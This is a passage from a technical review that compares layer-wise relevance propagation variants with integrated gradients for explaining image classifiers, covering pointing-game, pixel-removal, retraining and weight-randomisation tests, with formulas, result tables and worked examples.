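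The older LRP rules do no better than IG here. absLRP and contrastive LRP treat the other classes similarly. absLRP starts the backward pass with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and $-1/N$ for each of the others, where $N$ is the number of classes. Evidence that supports every class equally then almost cancels. This also removes nearly all of the arbitrary shift in the logits that distorted the grid scores of Gairola and colleagues.

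IG could have the same advantage if it were applied to the chosen logit minus the average of the others. Vukadin and colleagues did not report testing this, so an unknown part of absLRP's lead comes from the contrast between classes rather than from LRP. They also applied absLRP, but not IG, to a vision transformer.

### How AttnLRP carries relevance through attention

Vision transformers need LRP rules that convolutional networks do not. ViT-B/16, the transformer from the FunnyBirds tests, represents each of an image's 196 patches by a list of numbers. In every attention block, linear layers first compute a query, a key and a value for each patch. If the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these for all patches, the attention layer computes

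$$Z = \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV ,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The entry $Z_{ij}$ measures how well the key of patch $j$ matches the query of patch $i$. Softmax converts each row of $Z$ into attention weights that add up to one, and each patch receives the weighted average of the values.

The ordinary LRP rules assume that a neuron multiplies its inputs by weights that stay fixed after training. In the attention products $AV$ and $QK^{\top}$, both factors depend on the image, so relevance may need to go to both. Softmax is also a problem because its output is not a sum of contributions.

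In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues, including the LRP developers Lapuschkin and Samek, introduced AttnLRP to fill these gaps. Nishankar and colleagues describe its backward pass through an attention layer.

1. Each entry of $O$ is a sum of products of an attention weight and a value. The relevance of the entry goes to these products in proportion to their size, with a small ε for stability. Each product then gives half of its relevance to the attention weight and half to the value.
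2. The relevance of the attention weights passes through softmax to the entries of $Z$. AttnLRP replaces softmax with its best linear approximation at the current input.
3. Each entry of $Z$ is again a sum of products, so its relevance goes half to the query and half to the key.
4. The ε-rule carries the relevance of the queries, keys and values back through the linear layers that computed them.

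With the derivative of softmax worked out, the formula that Nishankar and colleagues give for the second step simplifies to

$$R_{Z_{ij}} = Z_{ij}\Big(R_{A_{ij}} - A_{ij}\sum_k R_{A_{ik}}\Big).$$

The bracket compares the relevance that an attention weight received with the relevance it would have received if the row's total had been divided in proportion to the attention weights. Suppose a patch attends to two patches with $Z$ values of 2 and 1, which give attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight received all the relevance, 3, the formula gives $2 \times (3 - 0.73 \times 3) = 1.61$ for the first match and $1 \times (0 - 0.27 \times 3) = -0.81$ for the second. The second value is negative because that match drew attention away from the patch that mattered, while the first drew attention to it.

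These two numbers add up to about 0.81, although the incoming relevance was 3. The constant term of the linear approximation absorbs the rest, much as a bias does in the basic rule. Splitting products in half conserves relevance, but the softmax step generally does not.

An experiment by Vukadin and colleagues suggests that relevance should be sent through the queries, keys and values of an attention layer. When they sent it only through the values, the combined score of absLRP on a vision transformer fell by 15% on ImageNet and 35% on Pascal VOC. When they sent it only through the queries and keys, the score fell by 51% and 44%. The result concerns their own rule and score, but the attention layers are of the same type.

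### AttnLRP and integrated gradients on ViT-B/16

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues compared thirteen methods, including AttnLRP and IG, on eight networks. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. Each heatmap explains the class that the network predicted. They developed neither AttnLRP nor IG, though they computed their scores with Quantus, software that Samek and Lapuschkin helped write.

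The table shows pointing game scores for the two methods and some of their rivals. LIME and attention rollout are two further explanation methods.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| IG | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| AttnLRP | not applicable | 0.83 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.64 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 |

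On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scores 0.19 higher than IG. With 1,000 photographs, chance variation in this difference is only about 0.02, so the lead is real for this network and test. IG scores barely higher than a random point, covering 8% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, while AttnLRP covers 56%.

However, the pointing game judges each heatmap only by its peak pixel, which may be unfair to noisy heatmaps. SmoothGrad, which averages out such noise and uses no LRP rule, scores 0.85, slightly more than AttnLRP. Blurring also greatly improved IG on grids of photographs. IG might therefore catch up in the pointing game if its heatmaps were blurred before the peak was located, which Nishankar and colleagues did not try.

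They also took the absolute value of all relevance before scoring. If the highest positive relevance is 7, on the dog, and a pixel on the sofa has −9, the peak moves to the sofa and a correct heatmap counts as a miss. Both methods produce negative values, so this could lower either one's score.

Like several earlier studies, the paper does not give IG's baseline or number of integration steps. A baseline of zeros here would have represented the average colour.

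On ResNet-50, IG scores 0.92 in the pointing game, but the test is saturated there and most other methods score at least as high. The study has no LRP result for this network because AttnLRP is a method for attention layers and the general LRP implementation in the Captum library rejected parts of every network tested. This is a limit of the software, since LRP does run on other ResNets, but it means the study cannot compare LRP with IG on convolutional networks.

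#### The stricter test leaves both methods out

Nishankar and colleagues treat the energy-based score with exact outlines as their main measure of localisation. They report it for only six methods, which don't include AttnLRP or IG. The pointing game result may not hold for this score, because the two measures rank the six methods differently on ViT-B/16.

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Pointing game, box | Energy-based, outline |
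|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| VarGrad | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Saliency (absolute gradient) | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 |

SmoothGrad loses its 0.09 lead over VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients instead of their average. Grad-CAM++ moves from last place, where it scored below chance, to second. Its peaks often fall outside the object, though its relevance as a whole is fairly well placed.

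Gradient × Input has the same pointing game score as integrated gradients (IG), 0.64, and places 31% of its relevance on the object, well above chance. If IG places a similar share there, its heatmaps contain more information about the object's position than this score indicates.

### Stability and faithfulness on the same photographs

The study also measured properties other than localisation. For stability, Nishankar and colleagues slightly altered each image three times and recorded the largest change in the heatmap. They used two measures of faithfulness:

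- **Faithfulness correlation** changes small random sets of pixels and correlates their total relevance with the change in the network's output.
- **Faithfulness estimate** removes pixels in steps and correlates the relevance removed at each step with the drop in the output.

| Measure on ViT-B/16 | Better if | AttnLRP | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change of the heatmap | lower | 0.926 | 1.110 |
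| Faithfulness correlation | higher | −0.009 | 0.012 |
| Faithfulness estimate | higher | −0.025 | 0.016 |

AttnLRP is somewhat more stable, but the difference is small compared with the range across methods, from 0.09 for attention rollout to 17.18 for Grad-CAM++. Rollout is stable because its heatmaps are nearly uniform and hardly localise anything, so stability doesn't guarantee a useful heatmap. The figures also come from a single run, and Nishankar and colleagues warn that a few extreme images dominate some of the averages.

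IG is slightly ahead on both measures of faithfulness, but all four values are close to zero. The methods did not differ significantly across the eight networks ($p = 0.57$), and Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the faithfulness correlation cannot rank methods in their setup. They changed 224 pixels at a time, less than 0.5% of the image, and repeated this 20 times per image instead of the software's default of 100. Other settings might separate the methods better.

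The faithfulness estimate varies more between methods, but its sign changes from network to network. For IG, it is 0.213 on one transformer and −0.056 on another. After a correction for testing five measures at once, the differences between methods just miss significance ($p = 0.055$), and Nishankar and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Neither test included AttnLRP, because the procedure requires each method to have a score on every network.

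Taking absolute values is a more serious fault here than in the pointing game. If a pixel lowers the logit by 3, a faithful heatmap gives it −3, and removing it should raise the output. Taking the absolute value wrongly predicts that the output will drop by 3. Both measures then give the heatmap a worse score, even though its original value was correct. IG's advantage of 0.041 on the faithfulness estimate is therefore weak evidence that it is the more faithful method.

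### Networks without LRP rules for their attention layers

Nishankar and colleagues could run AttnLRP on only one of their seven transformers. The published software has no specific rules for the attention layers of the other six and falls back on a general composite for them. They left those results blank because a poor score would have reflected the missing rules, not the method. IG needs only gradients, so it ran on all seven.

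| Network | How it combines information from different places | Attention rules in AttnLRP | Pointing game, IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | attention between all patches | yes | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | attention within shifting windows | no | 0.66 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | attention with a reduced set of keys and values | no | 0.64 |
| MaxViT-S | attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | no | 0.62 |
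| MobileViT-v2 | convolutions mixed with attention | no | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention, without softmax | no | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention, without softmax | no | 0.90 |

The gaps for Swin and PVT-v2 look easier to close than the one for EfficientViT. Swin and PVT-v2 still use softmax and matrix products, so the existing formulas should apply once someone works out how to handle Swin's windows and PVT-v2's reduced keys. EfficientViT has no softmax in its attention layers and would need its own rules.

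IG does much better on the last three networks than on the first four, so its poor result on ViT-B/16 does not hold for transformers in general. The exact figures are less certain, because the pointing game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 may come from fewer images than the 1,000 the paper states. On these networks, the scores of all eleven methods are multiples of 0.02, which is what 50 photographs would produce but would be very unlikely with 1,000. The scores for ViT-B/16, the only network with results for both methods, do not show this pattern.

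## Tests that remove pixels

Pixel-removal tests replace the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest, run the network again and record how far its output falls. Unlike localisation scores, they don't depend on someone's outline of the object, which may not be what the classifier relied on. They measure faithfulness more directly, but the altered images cause other problems.

### Pixel flipping

The basic procedure, pixel flipping, works as follows.

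1. Compute a heatmap for one class and rank the pixels by relevance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fill value, such as the average colour. Some studies replace one pixel at a time, others a tenth of the image.
3. Run the altered image through the network and record the logit or the probability of the class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing of the original image remains.
5. Plot the outputs against the share of pixels replaced and compute the area under the curve.
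6. Average the areas over many images and compare the methods.

The area under this curve is the deletion score. Lower is better, because removing the pixels that matter should make the output drop early. The insertion score comes from the opposite procedure, which starts with nothing but the fill value and puts the original pixels back, most relevant first. Higher is better here. If $S_n$ is the set of the $n$ most relevant of $N$ pixels, the scores are

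$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{n=0}^{N} f(x \text{ without } S_n), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{n=0}^{N} f(\text{only } S_n \text{ of } x).$$

Suppose a picture of a cat has four pixels, two for each ear, and the network outputs 1 if at least one whole ear is visible and 0 otherwise. Heatmap A ranks both pixels of the left ear above those of the right ear, while heatmap B's ranking alternates between the ears.

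| Heatmap and test | 0 pixels | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, insertion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B, insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A, deletion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, deletion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Heatmap A scores better on insertion because inserting its first two pixels completes an ear, while heatmap B scores better on deletion because deleting its first two pixels damages both ears. Neither heatmap is more correct, since all four pixels play the same role. The two scores can rank heatmaps differently whenever an image contains more evidence than the network needs.

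Many papers therefore report the insertion score minus the deletion score, which is 0 for both heatmaps. The difference also averages 0 for a random ranking, because the pixels shown during insertion and the pixels left during deletion are both random sets. The chance level is therefore 0 for the difference, while for either score alone it depends on the network and the fill value.

### Removing random sets of pixels

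Ancona and colleagues tested random sets of inputs instead of ranking pixels. They replaced each set of $n$ inputs with zeros and measured the drop in the output. For each $n$, from a single input up to about 80% of all inputs, they drew 100 sets and computed the correlation between the drop and the set's total relevance. They averaged these correlations over about a thousand samples from each dataset. The datasets covered handwritten digits, small colour pictures, ImageNet photographs and film reviews.

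The tests on film reviews used two networks, a recurrent one and a very shallow one. On the shallow network, the ε-rule and IG gave equivalent results because the network treated each word nearly independently of the others. It therefore behaved like a linear model, for which the two methods are identical. The relevances from both methods also matched the measured drops for almost every set size.

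The methods differed most in networks with sigmoid or softplus activations. IG worked in these networks, but the ε-rule failed, probably because of the large ratios described earlier. This matters little for most current image classifiers, which rarely use these functions in their hidden layers.

In ReLU networks, IG with a baseline of zero and the basic LRP rule give different heatmaps because biases can make neurons switch on or off along the integration path. Without biases, halving the brightness of an image halves every activation and leaves the same neurons active. The gradient is then the same at every integration step, so the two methods give the same heatmap.

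The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Removing either input by setting it to 0 changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 0.5 to each input, and these scores sum to the drop in output when both are removed. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation assigns 0 to both inputs and the whole output to the bias.

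Ancona and colleagues saw a similar effect when they flipped pixels in a picture of a handwritten zero. They compared IG with occlusion, which scores each pixel by removing it alone. Flipping pixels in occlusion's order had a larger effect at first, but IG's order had a larger effect after about 20 pixels. They suggest that several pixels in the middle of the digit carried the same evidence, so no single one mattered much.

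On Inception V3, the largest image classifier tested, all the gradient-based methods, including IG and the ε-rule, often got the sign wrong, predicting a drop in the output when removing pixels raised it, or the reverse. The agreement on the shallow network is therefore little evidence of how faithful either method is on a deep one.

### Insertion and deletion on ResNet-50

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, ran both methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They set removed pixels to zero and recorded the probability of each photograph's true class. They were mainly promoting a new version of LRP for networks with skip connections, and used ordinary LRP and IG as baselines. The scores are percentages.

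| Method on ResNet-50 | Insertion, higher is better | Deletion, lower is better | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε-rule | 9.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| LRP, ε-rule in upper layers, α1β0-rule in lower layers | 8.6 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| IG | 5.2 | 6.2 | −1.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 49.7 | 12.6 | 37.1 |
| Their version of LRP, same mixture of rules | 64.6 | 0.2 | 64.4 |

Ordinary LRP scores better on insertion and IG scores better on deletion, the same pattern as heatmaps A and B. The network recognises partly hidden photographs more easily with LRP's ranking than with IG's, whether the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked pixels are left visible. This would happen if LRP's ranking kept neighbouring pixels together while IG's scattered them, because scattered holes damage every part of the picture. Otsuki and colleagues do not examine this explanation.

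IG's better deletion score doesn't show that it found the important pixels. Reversing its ranking would swap its two scores, giving 6.2 for insertion and 5.2 for deletion, which is better on both tests. LRP's insertion and deletion scores differ by 1.1, which is also close to chance. On photographs of birds, LRP again did better on insertion and IG on deletion, with scores of 5.8 and 4.7 for LRP and 2.0 and 1.5 for IG.

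The LRP baseline's difference of 1.1 probably understates what LRP can do on a ResNet. The new version divides relevance at the end of each block between the skip connection and the layers it bypasses, in proportion to the size of their outputs. If the skip connection outputs 3 and the layers output −1, the skip connection gets three quarters. A simpler variant, which sent no relevance through skip connections that merely copy their input, still reached a difference of 51.0. Rao and colleagues also got good grid scores from a composite on ResNet152 after merging its batch normalisation layers with their neighbours.

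Another step in the method shows how much the layout of the removed pixels can matter. Otsuki and colleagues round the relevance values to eight levels, which raised the difference of the simpler variant from 37.6 to 51.0. Rounding only erases the order of pixels within a level, so the gain must come from how the software orders ties. If it takes tied pixels row by row, for instance, the test removes solid bands instead of scattered points. Rounding or blurring the IG heatmaps might have changed their scores too.

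### Pixel flipping on newer networks

Achtibat and colleagues reported in 2024 that AttnLRP outperformed IG in pixel flipping on a vision transformer. A more detailed comparison exists for VMamba, a network without attention layers that scans the image patches in four directions and carries a running memory from patch to patch.

In *MambaLIFT*, a preprint that has not passed peer review, Kakati and Puhan (2026) compared their own method with IG and with MambaLRP, a version of LRP for such networks. They replaced pixels with the average colour in steps of 10% and recorded the logit of the predicted class. Their score is the area under the logit curve when the least relevant pixels are replaced first, minus the area when the most relevant are replaced first. Higher scores are better, and chance is again 0. They chose the settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and computed the scores below on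 1,000 others.

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| IG, average colour as baseline | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| IG, average over four noise baselines | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| LRP, basic rule with a special rule for normalisation | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| MambaLRP, γ = 0.25 | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLRP clearly beats IG on both networks in either order of removal. On VMamba-T, its area is lower than that of IG with noise baselines when the most relevant pixels are removed first (3.50 against 4.12) and higher when the least relevant are removed first (7.37 against 6.66).

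The settings can still reverse the result. On the images that Kakati and Puhan used for tuning, MambaLRP scored 3.85 with γ = 0.25 and 1.89 with γ = 0. IG scored 0.32 with the average colour as its baseline, 2.11 with a blurred copy of the image and 2.52 with noise. MambaLRP with γ = 0 therefore did worse than IG with the blurred or noise baseline.

Surprisingly, the average colour was IG's worst baseline. This colour also replaced the removed pixels, so with this baseline IG's relevances add up to exactly the drop in the logit when every pixel is removed. Getting this total right evidently did not help IG much in ordering the pixels. Part of the gain from noise may come from averaging four heatmaps, since averaging over noisy copies also lifts SmoothGrad well above the plain gradient methods.

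Kakati and Puhan sort pixels by absolute relevance, so strong evidence against the class counts as important, which may put IG at a disadvantage. Suppose a logit of 2 is the sum of three pixels that contribute 5, −4 and 1, and a heatmap gives exactly these values. With pixels sorted by signed relevance, the most-relevant-first test gives logits of 2, −3, −4 and 0, and the heatmap's score is 4.5. With pixels sorted by absolute relevance, the test gives 2, −3, 1 and 0, and the score falls to 2, although the heatmap is perfect. A γ-rule weakens negative contributions, so this sorting probably lowers MambaLRP's score less than IG's.

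Kakati and Puhan had no obvious reason to favour either LRP or IG, since they were comparing both with their own method. They also tried several settings of each, which most researchers don't do for their baselines.

#### When small masks reveal nothing

Faithfulness correlation, which replaces small random sets of pixels, gave values near zero in the single-photograph tests on ViT-B/16. The same lead author and colleagues found this on many more networks in *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026), which extends LRP to transformers that AttnLRP's rules did not fully cover. Across 118 pairs of network and explanation method, the average correlation lay between −0.07 and 0.09. They conclude that the measure cannot separate the methods, because hiding a small region barely changes the output of such robust networks.

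Comparing these averages with the spread between single images, about 0.23, is too strict. The main benchmark uses 100 images, and an average over that many has an uncertainty of only about 0.02. Even so, the most extreme of 118 such averages would reach about ±0.06 by chance alone, so very little signal is left.

Not every test that removes pixels fails this way. Kakati and Puhan found large differences between methods by removing pixels in order until none of the image was left. They used different networks, but the size of the mask probably matters too. Once a tenth or half of the image is gone, even a robust network has to rely on what remains.

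Nishankar and colleagues instead compare heatmaps with Shapley values. They estimate these values by switching off regions of the image one after another, in 64 random orders, and averaging how much each region changes the output. The table gives the rank correlation between these values and each heatmap, averaged over 50 images.

| Network | HiLRP | IG | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
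| PVT-v2 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Each value has an uncertainty of about ±0.06, so on all three networks HiLRP leads IG by more than chance would explain. However, the paper promotes HiLRP, and its main text does not give IG's baseline. On VMamba, changing the baseline multiplied IG's pixel-flipping score by six, so a better baseline might narrow the gap here too. The comparison also involves switching off parts of an image, so it shares pixel flipping's main weakness.

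### The problem of images with holes

The main objection to all these tests is that the output may fall only because the altered images are unlike the training data. If black squares replace a dog's face, for example, the network may react to the edges of the squares rather than to the missing face. A heatmap that highlights the places where squares disrupt the network most could then score higher than one that correctly highlights the evidence.

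#### Changing the fill value

If the holes themselves affect the output, the result should depend on what fills them. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three fill values on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The paper compared several LRP variants with its own method but did not include IG. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score on ViT-Base.

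| Method | Average colour | Black | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| AH+LN, an earlier LRP variant for transformers | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| PE-LRP, which also tracks the position of patches | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Their own method, GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

AttnLRP scores better than AH+LN with two of the fill values but worse with black. The same reversal occurs on DeiT-Base, a second transformer, so it is unlikely to be specific to one network. GradSkip's lead is much larger and holds for every fill value.

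AttnLRP may not have run in its best setting, though. In the same study, it scored 0.48 in the pointing game on ViT-Base, far below the 0.83 on ViT-B/16 in the single-photograph tests. The two studies used different photographs, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Kakati and Puhan repeated their test with a blurred copy of the image as the fill, which leaves softer edges than a uniform colour. MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP shrank from 0.28 to about 0.06 on VMamba-T, and the two methods scored practically the same on VMamba-B. MambaLRP's lead over IG with noise baselines was far more robust, falling only from 1.34 to roughly 1.2 on VMamba-T.

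Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) studied the problem more systematically in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, comparing 40 ways of filling in the removed pixels, from a uniform colour to realistic patches made by a generative model. Rankings of explanation methods contradicted one another depending on the fill and on whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first. Subtracting the area under the curve for one removal order from the area for the other, as Kakati and Puhan do, gave much more consistent rankings.

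The subtraction helps because both orders produce images with equally large holes, so any drop in the logit that the holes cause equally in both cancels. The drop does not cancel if one order leaves solid patches and the other leaves scattered points, so heatmaps with different textures can still score unfairly high or low. MambaLIFT's shrinking lead also shows that the subtraction doesn't settle which method is better when their scores are close.

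#### Retraining after removal

Another reply is to make images with holes part of the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the most relevant pixels in each image with the average colour.
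3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A good heatmap should lower the accuracy more than random removal does.

In ROAR, IG did no better than removing pixels at random. Squaring IG heatmaps and averaging them over noisy copies of each image did much better, which is consistent with the gains from averaging and blurring in other tests. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP, so their results don't directly compare the two methods.

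Their control experiment also shows why retraining matters. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, a retrained network still classified about 64% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with about 77% for intact images. The remaining 10% of pixels evidently hold most of the information needed for classification. A large drop in accuracy without retraining can therefore occur because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels.

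But ROAR tests a newly trained network, not the one that the heatmap was meant to explain. The original network may have relied on a cat's ears, and the heatmap may have marked them correctly, but the new network can learn to use the tail instead and lose no accuracy. The heatmap would then look useless. If ROAR removes exactly the pixels of the cat, the new network can also learn to recognise the cat-shaped hole. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding out which pixels carry information about the class than which ones a particular network used.

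FunnyBirds avoids this problem by training a network on birds with randomly missing parts and then explaining that same network. The approach only works if the classifier was trained on images with parts removed, so it can't test whether heatmaps are faithful to a network already trained on ordinary photographs.

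## Tests that randomise the network's weights

Pixel-removal tests change the image but not the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) instead keeps the image and replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. If a heatmap stays the same after this, it cannot depend on anything the network learned.

### Randomising from the top down

The main version of the test works as follows.

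1. Compute a heatmap for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one that computes the logits, with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original. Low similarity counts as a pass.

Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in several ways, including the rank correlation between pixels and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. They tested Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs and smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

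The plain gradient passed the test, while Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed. For IG, the result depends on whether the signs of the attributions are kept. After several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible in the IG heatmap, and the rank correlation with the original heatmap stayed high when absolute values were used. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop for IG on an Inception network after randomising only the last layer.

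The outline remains after randomisation because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in IG does not depend on the weights. Suppose four pixels differ from the baseline by 8, 4, 2 and 1. Their average gradients are 1, −1, 1 and −1 before randomisation and 1, 1, −1 and −1 afterwards. The relevances then change from 8, −4, 2 and −1 to 8, 4, −2 and −1. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1, but the rank correlation of the signed values is 0.2.

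IG heatmaps therefore do change when the weights are randomised, but taking absolute values hides most of the change. The visible outline is still a problem for anyone who judges heatmaps by eye. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on digits with randomly shuffled labels, and the digit's shape remained clear in the IG heatmaps. They warn that an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation.

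Adebayo and colleagues tested LRP only in an appendix, where they ran the ε-rule on handwritten digits. In the main text, they group this rule with IG as a method that approximates the gradient times the input. They did not test the α1β0-rule, so their paper is not evidence for or against the LRP settings people use on photographs.

### How positive-only rules lose the upper layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf filled this gap and explained why many LRP settings fail. Their argument starts from the fact that one backward step of LRP is a matrix multiplication. Column $j$ of the matrix $Z_l$ lists the shares of neuron $j$'s relevance that go to each neuron below it. The heatmap is the product of all these matrices and the relevance at the top:

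$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_L\, R^{(L)} .$$

The α1β0-rule ignores negative contributions, so its matrices have no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which all columns are multiples of one another. Multiplying a rank-one matrix by any vector gives the same pattern, changed only in scale or sign.

A network with two neurons per layer shows the effect. Suppose every layer has the matrix

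$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and that the relevance for "cat" starts entirely on the left neuron and the relevance for "dog" entirely on the right one.

| Layers passed | "Cat": pixel A | "Cat": pixel B | "Dog": pixel A | "Dog": pixel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.280 | 0.560 | 0.440 |
| 4 | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
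| 8 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.666 | 0.334 |

After one layer the two classes favour different pixels. After eight layers their heatmaps are practically the same, and both favour pixel A.

Negative shares can prevent this. If the columns are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which the basic rule allows, two layers turn the relevance for "cat" into (5, −4) and for "dog" into (−4, 5). The patterns stay opposite, but the numbers grow with each layer, which fits the noisy heatmaps the basic rule gives in deep networks.

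The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so Sixt, Granz and Landgraf also simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. Chains of positive matrices converged to a single direction, within rounding error, after seven multiplications.

The theorem excludes matrices in which two columns have no overlap, meaning that two neurons share no inputs. This is common in convolutional layers, where distant neurons receive input from separate parts of the image. Convergence there is slower and at first only local. The pattern within each region becomes fixed, while the upper layers can still determine how much relevance each region gets.

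### Which settings of LRP failed

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network on 200 images. They randomised weights from the top and also ran two tests that left the trained network intact. In one, they explained a random class instead of the true one. In the other, they started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if both point in the same direction.

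| Setting of LRP | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | no convergence | no convergence |
| α1β0-rule in every layer | strong convergence | strong convergence |
| αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 | convergence | convergence |
| αβ-rule with α = 5, β = 4 | weaker convergence, noisier heatmaps | considerable convergence |
| Composites with α = 1 or 2 | only in the convolutional layers | across the whole image |

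The converging methods gave almost the same heatmap for a random class as for the original one, with an SSIM close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. According to the paper, contrastive LRP, which subtracts the heatmap for the other classes, does not remove the convergence. The subtraction only brings out the small remaining difference.

When the upper layers of VGG-16 were randomised, the heatmaps from composites changed mostly by brightening or dimming whole regions. This is consistent with the grid tests, where a composite only has to favour the right photograph. The ResNet-50 result is less consistent with those tests, because Rao and colleagues got high grid scores from a similar composite on ResNet152. Any convergence in ResNet152 still left enough information to pick one photograph out of four.

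Sixt, Granz and Landgraf did not measure IG, but they argue that it cannot have this problem because it averages ordinary gradients, whose matrices contain negative entries. The argument seems sound, but it does not apply to IG's other faults. Sixt and Landgraf also helped develop the rival method that did best in Schulz and colleagues' bounding-box test.

### The reply from the developers of LRP

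In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues dispute that a low score in the randomisation test means an explanation is bad. Five of the six authors helped invent LRP. They found that several LRP settings scored worse than IG in the randomisation test, but clearly better in a test that covered the regions of the image rated most relevant.

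For this comparison, Binder and colleagues used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 most relevant regions, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy and recorded how far the probability of the class fell. The two tests contradict each other, but this doesn't show which one is wrong. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that pixel removal has its own faults.

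#### What survives the random weights

The stronger argument is that a network with random upper layers still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot use it, so a correct heatmap should give the lake no relevance before or after randomisation and must therefore stay partly the same.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a randomised neuron receives as many strong activations as weak ones, and each strong one is at least five times as large as any weak one. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group contributes more in at most 6% of random draws.

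Skip connections preserve even more of the network's behaviour under randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the logits still correlated strongly with the original ones, and the LRP heatmap barely changed. The relevance passed through the skip connection stayed practically constant, which is correct because that connection bypasses the randomised layer.

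#### Noise passes the test

Binder and colleagues also show that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two heatmaps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and so is almost the whole factor. A method that ignored the network and printed new random numbers each time would pass with an excellent score.

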